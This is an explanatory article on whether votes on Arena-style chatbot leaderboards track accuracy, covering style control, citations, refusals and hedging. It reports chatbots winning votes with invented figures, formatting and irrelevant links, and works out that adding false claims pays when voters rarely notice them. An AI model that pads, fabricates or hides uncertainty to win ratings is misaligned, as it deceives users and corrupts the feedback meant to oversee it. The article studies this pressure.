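The post describes two battles. In one, the winning answer said Dorothy speaks a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly said she speaks it when she arrives in Oz. In the other, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at the same depth the rectangular pan holds 84% more batter. As one commenter on the forum noted, neither question takes expertise to settle. A voter could check the first by watching half an hour of the film and the second by comparing the pan sizes with craft paper.

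In May 2026 Surge AI launched a rival leaderboard, Antidote, and published two more examples from Arena's data. In the first, a user had asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer was an enthusiastic five-year plan with sample portfolios, a growth table and invented financial figures for real Indian companies. The losing answer was that this would take a ten-million-fold return and was mathematically impossible. The money would have to grow about 25-fold every year, so the losing answer was right for practical purposes. Surge AI misstated the amount, writing that the winner had promised a trillion dollars. In the second example, a user asked for the five best companies to work for. The voter preferred an answer in which five large technology companies held the top places in three published rankings, but Surge AI says none of this was true.

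These cases prove that false answers sometimes beat true ones on Arena, but Surge AI chose them to make its point, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The 52% disagreement rate is meant to measure that, but the company left out most of the information needed to interpret it. Surge AI did not describe how it picked the 500 votes, who judged them, or whether two people judged the same battle and agreed. It also did not say how many disagreements were about facts rather than, for example, a preference for the shorter of two accurate answers.

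Sampling error for 500 randomly chosen votes would be about four points either way, too small to explain a figure as high as 52%. But 52% can't be the rate of random error across Arena. If 52% of votes went to the wrong answer at random, every win rate would lie between 48% and 52%, and GPT-4-Turbo could not have won 81.2% of its battles against Llama-2-13b. The sample may have contained mostly close battles, Surge AI's reviewers may have had different tastes from the voters, or the voters may share a bias that the reviewers don't. The company's argument depends on the third explanation, but the published figure isn't enough to distinguish it from the other two.

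The claim about two seconds has even less support, since Surge AI gave no measurements of how long people take to vote. In the founders' early data, the average answer was 269 tokens (word fragments that language models process), or around 200 English words. Reading two such answers at an ordinary pace takes more than a minute and a half. Anyone who votes after two seconds has seen little more than the layout, but it is unknown how many people vote that quickly.

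Arena does have quality controls, although Surge AI wrote that it has none. Zhao and colleagues listed several, including bot detection, a daily limit on votes from one network address and the founders' check for improbable voting patterns. They added that these measures are better at catching bots than at telling careful votes from careless ones, so the company's concern about careless voters was reasonable.

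Some commenters defended the voters. One wrote that he asks about niche subjects he knows well so that he can spot mistakes, and he assumed that others do the same. Another replied that this commenter was probably not typical. A third quoted Arena's instructions, which asked voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs", and said those needs might be entertainment or winning an argument. The person with $1,200 may have wanted a fantasy, in which case the vote was sincere and followed the instructions. Such a vote would still train a reward model to score invented company figures above an honest refusal.

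Another commenter argued that voters don't have to be experts as long as they are right more than half the time. This doesn't hold if voters tend to make the same errors, and in both Antidote examples the voter picked the more elaborately formatted answer.

Surge AI has a financial interest in the outcome. According to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, the company works with more than a million labellers and specialists and has contracts with a majority of the most valuable AI laboratories. If laboratories stop trusting free votes, they have more reason to buy expert judgments. Arena's founders had the opposite interest when they audited their own site, but unlike Surge AI, they published their agreement rates, which outsiders can use to challenge their conclusion.

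### How often experts disagree with each other

Interpreting a 52% disagreement rate requires knowing how often careful judges disagree with each other, which varies a great deal by task. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers compared research ideas written by chatbots, and their agreement on overall quality was just 56.8%. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset in which ordinary paid workers and screened specialists judged the same pairs of answers. Two specialists who judged the same pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. On tasks like these, Surge AI's reviewers could have disagreed with about half of the votes even if the voters had been specialists.

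Experts can disagree even about questions of fact. *NewsBench* (2026) had expert fact-checkers judge individual claims from AI-written news reports, and their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Checkers can read the same sources and reasonably differ on whether they add up to "most". Experts also miss errors. When senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false, they found that the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of cases. An audit of Arena votes therefore needs at least two checkers per battle and a separate category for questions that the evidence can't settle.

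The team behind SciArena, a site where researchers vote on chatbots' answers about scientific literature, used a category of this kind when it reviewed 133 of the community's votes. *SciArena* (2025) reports that the project's own authors judged 73.7% of the votes clearly reasonable, 17.3% acceptable but debatable, and 9.0% incorrect. The error rate is therefore 9% if the debatable votes count as acceptable and 26% if they count as errors. Surge AI published only a single figure for disagreement, so its readers can't separate debatable votes from incorrect ones.

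Paid workers and specialists can also disagree about many answers and still rank the models the same way. In MultiPref, the majority of workers and the majority of specialists chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the pairs that had a clear majority in both groups. *Whose Gold?* nevertheless found that both groups ranked the models in the same order. Random errors would produce this result when the models differ enough in strength. When many models are of similar strength, as at the top of Arena, the same amount of disagreement could change their ranks.

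Arena's expert rankings restrict which prompts count but don't add a second check of the votes. The Arena Expert categories date from November 2025 and cover expert-level problems from real work. Arena's help page describes the Expert Leaderboard as a ranking on prompts written by expert contributors. People who ask expert questions probably know more about the subject than the average voter, but the ranking still relies on their judgment alone.

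*BigCodeArena* (2025) repeated the founders' method on the site of the same name, where people compare pieces of code by running them. Two programmers with more than five years' experience relabelled 470 conversations without knowing which models had written the code. They ran every program and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original voters in 80.4% of cases and the other in 86.0%, and they agreed with each other in 83.2%, so the voters matched an expert's choices about as often as a second expert did. The voters could spot many faults by running both programs before choosing, whereas someone comparing two answers about *The Wizard of Oz* has to look elsewhere to find out which one is right.

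## Formatting and length: what style control shows and cannot show

A voter can see an answer's length and layout without checking anything it says. Surge AI complained in 2025 that voters reward these features, but Arena's founders had already tried to measure their effect. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024, reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on the leaderboard, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience of them suggested. The founders suspected that the cause was length and markdown, the typed marks, such as asterisks, that a chat site displays as bold text, headers and lists.

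### The adjusted formula

LMSYS counted four things in every answer: its tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. It then added the differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model, a method that Arena calls style control:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

The two ξ terms are the models' strengths, as before. Each *z* is the difference between A's answer and B's on one of the four features, and each γ (gamma) measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. If the answers match on all four features, every *z* is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. The computer fits the strengths and the gammas together.

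LMSYS measured each difference in proportion to the total. If *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two answers, then *z* starts as:

$$\frac{a - b}{a + b}$$

On this measure, a 520-token answer is about 2% longer than a 500-token one, while a 40-token answer is 33% longer than a 20-token one, although both gaps are 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled the differences so that one unit of *z* is one standard deviation, which reflects how much the differences vary from battle to battle.

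The method can separate the effect of answer length from model strength because a model's answers vary in length. If chatbots win more often than usual when they happen to write the longer answer, the gamma for length rises. This lowers the scores of models that write at length in every battle. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, a lead of 100 points, and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer. With LMSYS's estimated length gamma of 0.249, A's adjusted lead is 57 points.

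The gamma for length means that one standard deviation of extra length goes with 28% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even match into a 56% win rate. The other gammas were much smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. But when LMSYS left length out, the gamma for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold text to 0.056. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the gamma for one feature can partly reflect the effects of the others.

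The adjustment moved some well-known models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for markdown | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but the model stayed sixth in LMSYS's overall results. On hard prompts, it rose only from fourth to third, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first.

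### From an option to the default

An early 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists the unadjusted rank first and the style-controlled rank beside it. An early version of xAI's Grok 3 ranked first without style control and third with it. Style control seems to have become the default within months. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company set the board for chatbots with web search to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" in August 2025 because style had different effects there. Arena would probably not have announced this if the ordinary model had been the default elsewhere. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control.

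In a post dated 22 April 2025, LMArena tested two more features, the number of emoji and tone. A Google model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them, by 54% to 46%, which LMArena attributed to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Adjusting for tone and emoji as well as formatting lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7.

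Arena's instructions to the Google model described a neutral tone as "Calm, factual, straightforward, objective, minimal emotion". Encyclopedias are written in that tone, so the results suggest that sounding like one puts a chatbot at a disadvantage on Arena. They don't show that accurate answers lose, because tone doesn't determine whether an answer is correct. Arena said it would soon add the new controls to every category, but it is unclear whether they became part of the standard ranking.

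The same technique can remove influences that should not affect a ranking. Since March 2026, Arena has turned some ordinary chats into battles, and it found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each of these biases to its formula. Being on the left does not make an answer better, so correcting for position is easy to justify. Correcting for length is harder to justify, because the extra length may itself improve the answer.

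### 137,293 French votes

The fullest recent test of style control comes from Compar:IA, a site like Arena that the French Ministry of Culture runs with the government's digital directorate. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations. Zilinskas works for the site. The researchers measured only the text a voter could see when voting, which matters because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

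They used the same kind of formula as LMSYS, with more features. Besides formatting and length, they measured readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety, which is the share of different words in a moving window of 50. They also standardised differences in another way, so their percentages can't be compared directly with Arena's gammas. Each figure below is the change in the odds of winning that goes with one standard deviation more of a feature, after allowing for which models were competing:

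| Feature | Measured alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Between two equally strong models, 19.0% higher odds means winning 54.3% of the time instead of 50%, and 11.0% means 52.6%. These advantages are modest in a single battle, but a model that always has the 11.0% advantage gains about 18 points of score. The figures for headers and lists shrink so much from left to right because these features usually appear together in longer answers. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore warn against treating any one of these figures as that feature's own contribution. The figures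 for bold text and vocabulary variety were the steadiest. The variety figure stayed positive when the researchers left out common function words or capitalised words, though it could reflect precise, subject-specific terms as much as good writing.

Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

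The study's breakdown by subject bears on factual questions. In one version of the analysis, bold text was associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning a vote across all subjects. The figure was 63.7% for politics and government, 43.9% for law, 36.0% for health, 20.9% for natural science and technology, and 15.0% for education. Voters may rely more on layout when answers are hard to check, since they can't test an answer about electoral law by trying it out, as they can with a recipe or a piece of code. But the smaller subjects have wide margins of error, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading much into the order. Code also doesn't fit this explanation well, since the figure for coding requests was 28.1% in a separate, rougher breakdown by task.

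The second breakdown is by length of conversation. With all features included, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the voter had asked one question, but only 3.1% higher odds after two or more. The figure for vocabulary variety fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%. The drop for bold text may occur because voters who have seen both models handle a follow-up question have more to judge than how the answers look. However, users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or be more careful. If the pattern carries over to Arena, it matters there because most voters in the founders' early data had asked only one question.

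### Bias or quality

These results fit two explanations. Formatting may sway voters regardless of an answer's content, in which case style control removes a bias. Or better answers may tend to be longer and better organised, so style control removes part of what made them better.

The case for bias starts from how hard it is to judge a good chatbot's answers. In the blog post *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke describes asking two models on Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India. Both gave long, detailed answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points, and he could not tell which was better. He argues that people then fall back on style, and that a longer answer seems slightly better because it contains more facts. He calls that purely a matter of style, which goes too far, since more facts can make an answer more useful if they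 are true.

Scale AI found that answers on SEAL Showdown won more often when they took longer to load, even after adjusting for length and formatting. The company guesses that users unconsciously take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but slow models may also give better answers. It also noted that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often answered without markdown and tended to rank low. Adjusting for markdown alone lifted o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI cautioned that some feature it had not measured could explain these patterns.

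The case for quality is that structure helps readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 103 studies in which headings, highlighting and similar cues improved how well people remembered and applied what they read. LMSYS gave the example of a model that writes out its reasoning step by step, which makes its answer longer and often better. On Compar:IA, models that format more also tend to have higher ratings, but the correlation of 0.60 fits both explanations because the ratings come from the same votes.

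More votes can't settle the matter, for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose that an answer's quality affects the vote with strength δ, and that when an answer has one standard deviation more bold text, its quality is on average higher by ρ. The analyst can count the bold text but can't see the quality. The fitted gamma is then roughly:

$$\text{fitted } \gamma \approx \gamma_{\text{true}} + \rho\,\delta$$

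The data show only the sum of the effects of formatting and quality. The 19.0% for bold text corresponds to a fitted gamma of about 0.17, which formatting alone could produce if ρ were zero, or quality alone if the true gamma were zero. Controlling for which model wrote each answer doesn't separate the two effects, because a model's answers vary in quality from one prompt to the next, and its best answers may also be its best organised.

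Liu (2026) predicted the winners in a set of 140,000 Arena battles from eleven features of the text, such as word count and bold text, without using its meaning. The predictions scored 0.656 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To reduce the effect of model strength, he then looked only at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. In those battles, predictions based on style scored 0.585, while predictions based on which models were competing scored 0.53. He concluded that when models are evenly matched, "the one that formats better wins". A score of 0.585 is too close to guessing to support that. Two models that are equal on average can also give unequal answers to a particular question, and the longer answer may be the correct one.

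Formatting can also reveal which model wrote an answer. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify the chatbot behind an answer 73.1% of the time from its markdown alone. Experienced voters may also recognise a favourite model by its formatting, in which case some of formatting's apparent advantage could be brand loyalty.

### Do adjusted rankings agree better with other tests?

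If style control removed a bias and little else, the adjusted ranking might be expected to agree better with tests that have answer keys. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings have the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
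|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (combines many tests) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |

The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well with all seven benchmarks than the unadjusted one did, though the differences could all be due to chance. The comparisons have so few models in common that they could easily miss a real improvement, and the largest omits GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest on the public board. Stronger models may also format more, in which case the adjustment discards useful information along with any bias. Adjusting for length and vocabulary as well could discard still more, which would fit the lower figures in the last column. These benchmarks mostly test difficult reasoning and programming,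 so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the adjusted ranking favours models that get everyday facts right.

People may trust an adjusted ranking because it puts the models they already thought were best near the top. LMSYS began with the feeling that Claude ranked too low, and style control raised its rank. GPT-5.3's jump to first place on Compar:IA looks plausible for the same reason. But the same adjustment moved Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th, well below the cheaper Flash Lite in fourth. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, without treating either as correct.

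### Changing the layout and nothing else

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would prepare two versions of an answer with identical wording, one with headers and bold text and one in plain paragraphs. Each voter would see one version, chosen at random, next to a rival answer. Since only the layout differs, any difference in win rate would come from it. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and markdown, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one. They predict that layout would matter more after one question than in a longer conversation.

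A trial comparing formatted and unformatted versions of the same answer would show whether formatting changes votes, but a voter who finds the formatted version easier to follow has a good reason to prefer it. To test voters' factual judgments, the researchers would also need a true and a false version of each answer. If formatting raised the win rate of the false version as much as that of the true one, voters would be rewarding presentation regardless of accuracy.

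*Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found average preference ratings of 3.79 and 3.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits poorly with the advantage of cheerful answers in Arena's data, and suggests that the advantage may partly reflect something other than tone. But the experiment varied only tone, not markdown, and people who rate one chatbot may react differently from people who compare two answers side by side.

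In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed participants pairs of answers in which one was objectively better, and found that they did not always trust the better one. Participants' own knowledge of the topic strongly influenced their decisions, and when they felt confident, some overlooked the explanations that came with an answer.

### Two answers with the same layout

Removing the effect of formatting would not make Arena's ranking a measure of truth, even if an experiment proved that the effect is pure bias. Suppose a user asks when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War. Model A's answer is 1648, which is correct, and model B's is 1658. Both answers are 120 tokens long, with one header and the date in bold. Every *z* in the formula is therefore zero, and style control does not change the result. If the voters don't know the date and don't look it up, they split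 evenly, and the formula gives the two models equal strength.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggests that such ties are realistic. Its participants rated correct and incorrect chatbot answers on gardening, mathematics and medicine. Before they learned which answers were correct, correctness explained only about 0.2% of the variation in their trust in an answer, after accounting for the other factors in the experiment. Once they knew, correctness had the largest effect on their opinions. They were study participants, not Arena voters, but they evidently cared about accuracy and had trouble detecting it.

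When a question involves a common misconception, such as the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, voters may prefer the false answer rather than rate the two answers as tied. If most do, and the two answers match in style, style control cannot attribute those votes to formatting or length, so they raise the estimated strength of the model that gave the false answer.

Style control can work against the more accurate model. The true answer about the Great Wall may need an extra paragraph to explain why so many people believe the myth. If that paragraph persuades voters, the accurate model wins with a longer answer, and style control attributes part of the win to length.

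## Citations, confidence and refusals: what voters accept as signs of accuracy

Voters who don't look anything up can still judge an answer's reliability by signs such as a link to a source and perhaps a confident tone. When a chatbot admits that it doesn't know, voters may credit its honesty or mark it down for leaving the question unanswered. Arena's votes provide good evidence on citations and refusals, but much less on confident wording.

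### Citations that don't support the claim

In March 2025 Arena added a tab for chatbots that search the web before they answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) released 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from the tab's first seven weeks. Two of Arena's founders are among the researchers. The models came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI, and their answers included links that voters could click. Users asked for a specific fact in only 19.3% of prompts, and in most of the others they asked for things like summaries, analysis or recommendations.

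The researchers also had more information about users' locations than Arena's older log provides. They used network addresses to locate 11,650 users in 136 countries, with 18.7% in the United States and 9.9% in Russia. To check that people weren't voting at random, they had three experts judge 100 battles. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random votes.

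Miroyan and colleagues applied the technique behind style control to the number of citations, and found that answers with more citations won more often. They then looked at whether the cited pages backed up the claims, which took several steps:

1. They drew about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request, 780 in all, and downloaded more than 20,000 web pages.
2. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims and paired each claim with the link beside it.
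3. The same model compared each claim with the text of the linked page and labelled the pair "support", "contradict" or "irrelevant".
4. The researchers counted the pairs of each kind in every answer and added the differences to the Bradley-Terry model.

The table gives the resulting coefficients, along with those for length and the total number of citations. If the researchers scaled these features as LMSYS did, each coefficient is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature. The last column shows how that increase would affect an otherwise even match.

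| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Change in odds of winning | Win rate in an even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | +40% | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | +23% | 55.2% |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.285 | +33% | 57.1% |
| Claims to which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.273 | +31% | 56.8% |
| Claims that the cited page contradicts | No clear effect | | |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues concluded that users don't distinguish between the two and may be swayed by the mere presence of a link. This is a striking result from a team that includes the site's founders, but the sample was small. Even if all 780 conversations ended in a decisive vote, each coefficient would have a margin of error of at least about ±0.14, so voters could still value supporting citations much more than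 irrelevant ones.

The analysis also can't show that voters preferred answers because of the links themselves. An answer with many irrelevant citations makes many claims, and voters may have liked the extra detail. The researchers did not report adjusting this analysis for length, and they call their results purely correlational. A firmer test would randomly attach different links to the same answer.

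The labels describe how a claim relates to a web page, not whether the claim is true. If an answer says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and links to a page that repeats the myth, the correct label is "support". A true claim with a badly chosen link gets "irrelevant". Some pages with that label were on a related topic, but the claim went slightly beyond what they said. Human experts checked some of the labels, but the researchers gave no error rate.

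Voters did not clearly penalise claims that the cited page contradicted, even though these should be the easiest to catch, because anyone who opens the link can see the contradiction. Voters may not have opened the links, or the 780 conversations may have contained too few contradictions to reveal a penalty.

The kind of source mattered less than the number of citations. With that number held constant, citing programming sites, blogs and forums, or social media was associated with 6% to 8% higher odds of winning, and citing Wikipedia and a few similar sites with 7% lower odds. The researchers read some of the rejected answers and found plausible reasons for voters to prefer the alternatives. Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. In one battle about sports news, the preferred answer cited a news outlet's sports section, which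 had more recent information.

### The same model with and without web search

Miroyan and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results reflect better on the voters. They entered two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arena's ordinary text battles, one of which could search the web, and removed the links from the answers. Over 544 battles, voters preferred the searching version 143 times and the other version 156 times, and called the rest ties. On requests for a specific fact, however, the searching version won more often, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Because the researchers compared eight kinds of request, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck is higher than that figure suggests.

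The voters saw no links, so something in the text must explain the extra votes. It may have been accuracy, since web search raised the accuracy of Gemini models to around 90% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. But the researchers credit the precise dates, names and statistics that search provides, and a voter can like a precise figure without knowing whether it is right.

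When the version without search competed on the search tab, it lost to searching models by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. Its disadvantage was clearest when users asked for a fact. But the searching models' answers to those requests also had links, so it's unclear whether voters preferred them for better information or for looking well sourced.

Among models that all search the web, votes had little to do with accuracy on short questions. The models that Miroyan and colleagues compared all scored between 89% and 93% on a sample of 500 SimpleQA questions, but their win rates on Arena's search tab ranged from 29% to 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 66.7% of its battles and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini won 29.3%, although GPT-4o mini answered slightly more of the questions correctly (91.2% against 90.6%). The longer answers that people request on Arena may differ more in accuracy than these short ones do.

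### Key facts and false additions

Voters may be rewarding useful content. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, tested this on a release of about 7,000 battles from the search tab, keeping the 5,103 in which the user asked a single question. For each battle, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the question, extracts from the cited pages and both answers, and had it list "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain. The lists averaged about 12.5 nuggets. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 judge whether each answer contained each nugget in full, in part or not at all, and turned these judgments into a score.

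When voters chose model A, its answer had the clearly higher nugget score 54.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for model B. The researchers' figures imply that the losing answer scored higher in roughly a quarter of decisive votes, and that in the rest the two scores were too close to separate them. When the scores did favour one answer, voters had chosen it nearly 70% of the time. Agreement was somewhat higher on questions that required a lot of knowledge.

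Some disagreements between voters and the nugget score aren't evidence that either is wrong. One user typed only "Potatoes". The answer with the higher nugget score covered history and nutritional value, but the user preferred the one about varieties and cooking methods.

These results are a reasonable reply to the claim that Arena's voters look only at presentation, since answers with more of the relevant facts tend to win. But the nugget score measures coverage, and an answer can cover a topic well while also containing falsehoods. Suppose a question has ten key facts. Answer A includes eight of them and adds four false statements. Answer B includes six and adds nothing. The two measures then point in opposite directions:

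| | Coverage (key facts included) | Factuality (claims that are true) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 of 10, or 80% | 8 of 12, or 67% |
| Answer B | 6 of 10, or 60% | 6 of 6, or 100% |

Answer A gets the higher nugget score because the score has no deduction for false additions. A false claim can even raise the score, because GPT-4.1 drew the nuggets partly from the two answers, and a plausible invention in one of them could end up on the list and earn that answer credit. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues repeated the analysis using the answers without web pages, agreement with the voters hardly changed, at 54.8% and 52.4%.

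Voters could reward coverage in the same way, even if they dislike falsehoods. Say that each relevant claim raises an answer's appeal by *b*, unless the voter notices that the claim is false, in which case it lowers the appeal by *c*. If voters notice a false claim with probability *q*, adding one changes the answer's appeal on average by:

$$b(1-q) - cq$$

The expected gain from adding a false claim is positive whenever *q* is less than *b*/(*b* + *c*). If a falsehood that voters notice hurts a response three times as much as an apparently good claim helps it, adding false claims helps on average as long as voters notice fewer than one in four. Neither study of the search tab measured how many they notice. The lack of a clear penalty for contradicted claims suggests that voters may not notice many.

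### Refusing and admitting ignorance

A chatbot that lacks a fact can also say so, but it tends to lose votes when it does. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied 49,938 Arena battles in which the user had asked one question. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a program to sort the rest. The program was 88% accurate on answers held back for testing.

He separated refusals, which withhold the answer, from disclaimers, which mention a problem but still attempt the task. He also separated ethical reasons from technical ones. A chatbot that won't explain how to hack a computer is refusing on ethical grounds. One that is asked for the current price of gold and replies that it has no access to live data is refusing on technical grounds. The win rates below count ties as a separate result:

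| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals did worst, but votes against them show little about how voters judge accuracy, because someone who votes against a refusal to tell a joke wants the joke. About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as harmful, including requests for mild humour and help with cheating in video games.

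Technical refusals are closer to "I don't know". Pasch estimated that they lowered the win rate by 21 percentage points, after adjusting for the models, answer length and the type of answer the rival gave. Refusals that engaged with the wording of the question did slightly better, but longer refusals did not clearly do better. His category combines ignorance with inability, so a chatbot that can't open a file counts the same as one that has no information about a treaty.

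The penalty is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the rival's answer was correct. A voter who gets a date from one chatbot and an apology from the other should choose the date unless it is wrong. In the gold example, a rival that also lacked live data could only offer an old price or an invented one, and a voter who chose it would be rewarding a guess. Pasch did not check the answers, so his figures combine sensible votes with votes for fabrications.

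*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment on people outside Arena. Participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with fabricated ones and least satisfied with refusals. Explaining a refusal made people considerably more satisfied with it, but those who received explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied on average, across all their answers, than those who received no refusals. This fits the idea that people prefer an invented answer to an honest refusal, although rating satisfaction is a different task from choosing between two answers.

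Refusals also tend to follow awkward questions, on which the vote might have gone differently anyway. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch's analysis doesn't establish cause and effect. He compares what users did after a chatbot refused a question with what they did after it answered a nearly identical one. Because whether the chatbot refuses in such cases is largely a matter of chance, the comparison isolates the effect of the refusal. In seven of the thirteen sets of conversations that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev measured whether people kept chatting rather than how they voted, and he concentrated on risky prompts, where most refusals are on ethical grounds. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena's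 votes to model how the prospect of a refusal affects people's choice of chatbot.

### Hedging and confident wording

Hedging means saying that an answer may be wrong. Pasch's category of technical disclaimers is the closest thing to a measure of hedging on Arena. In one of his examples, a user asks for Real Madrid's weekend line-up, and the chatbot says it can't be sure before suggesting a likely team.

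Pasch estimated that a technical disclaimer lowered an answer's chance of winning by 9.8 percentage points and raised its chance of losing by 10.6. Adding one to an ordinary answer would therefore reduce its share of decisive votes from 52% to about 38%. Few battles involve a disclaimer, however. A chatbot that added one to 5.7% of its answers, the average rate in his data, would have an Arena score about six points lower than one that never did.

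The disclaimer may not explain all of this. Chatbots add disclaimers when they lack information, so the rest of the answer may be worse too. Many disclaimers at the time were also stock phrases such as "as an AI language model", which people may have found tiresome for reasons unrelated to doubt. A short "probably" in a good answer might not put voters off at all.

On the search tab, answers with more caveats sometimes did well. When users asked for a summary of information, 71.7% of the answers from searching models stated limits or uncertainties, compared with 52.2% of those from the model without search. Voters leaned towards the searching models on these requests, though the lead could be due to chance. The caveats evidently did not ruin the answers for voters, although better information may have outweighed them.

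Older research on other raters supports the suspicion that voters favor answers that sound confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that annotators missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues examined preference data used to train chatbots and found a bias against answers that expressed uncertainty. Both results make a similar bias among Arena's voters more likely, but they don't show how large it would be.

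The evidence on length and formatting is much stronger than the evidence on confidence, though Surge AI listed the three together as if they were equally well established. The evidence on length and formatting comes from exact counts on two separate sites. The evidence on confidence from Arena is one analysis of explicit disclaimers, which a program identified with some errors. It suggests that voters penalise a chatbot for announcing its limits. It doesn't show whether they prefer an emphatic statement to a plain one, because both count as ordinary answers in Pasch's categories.

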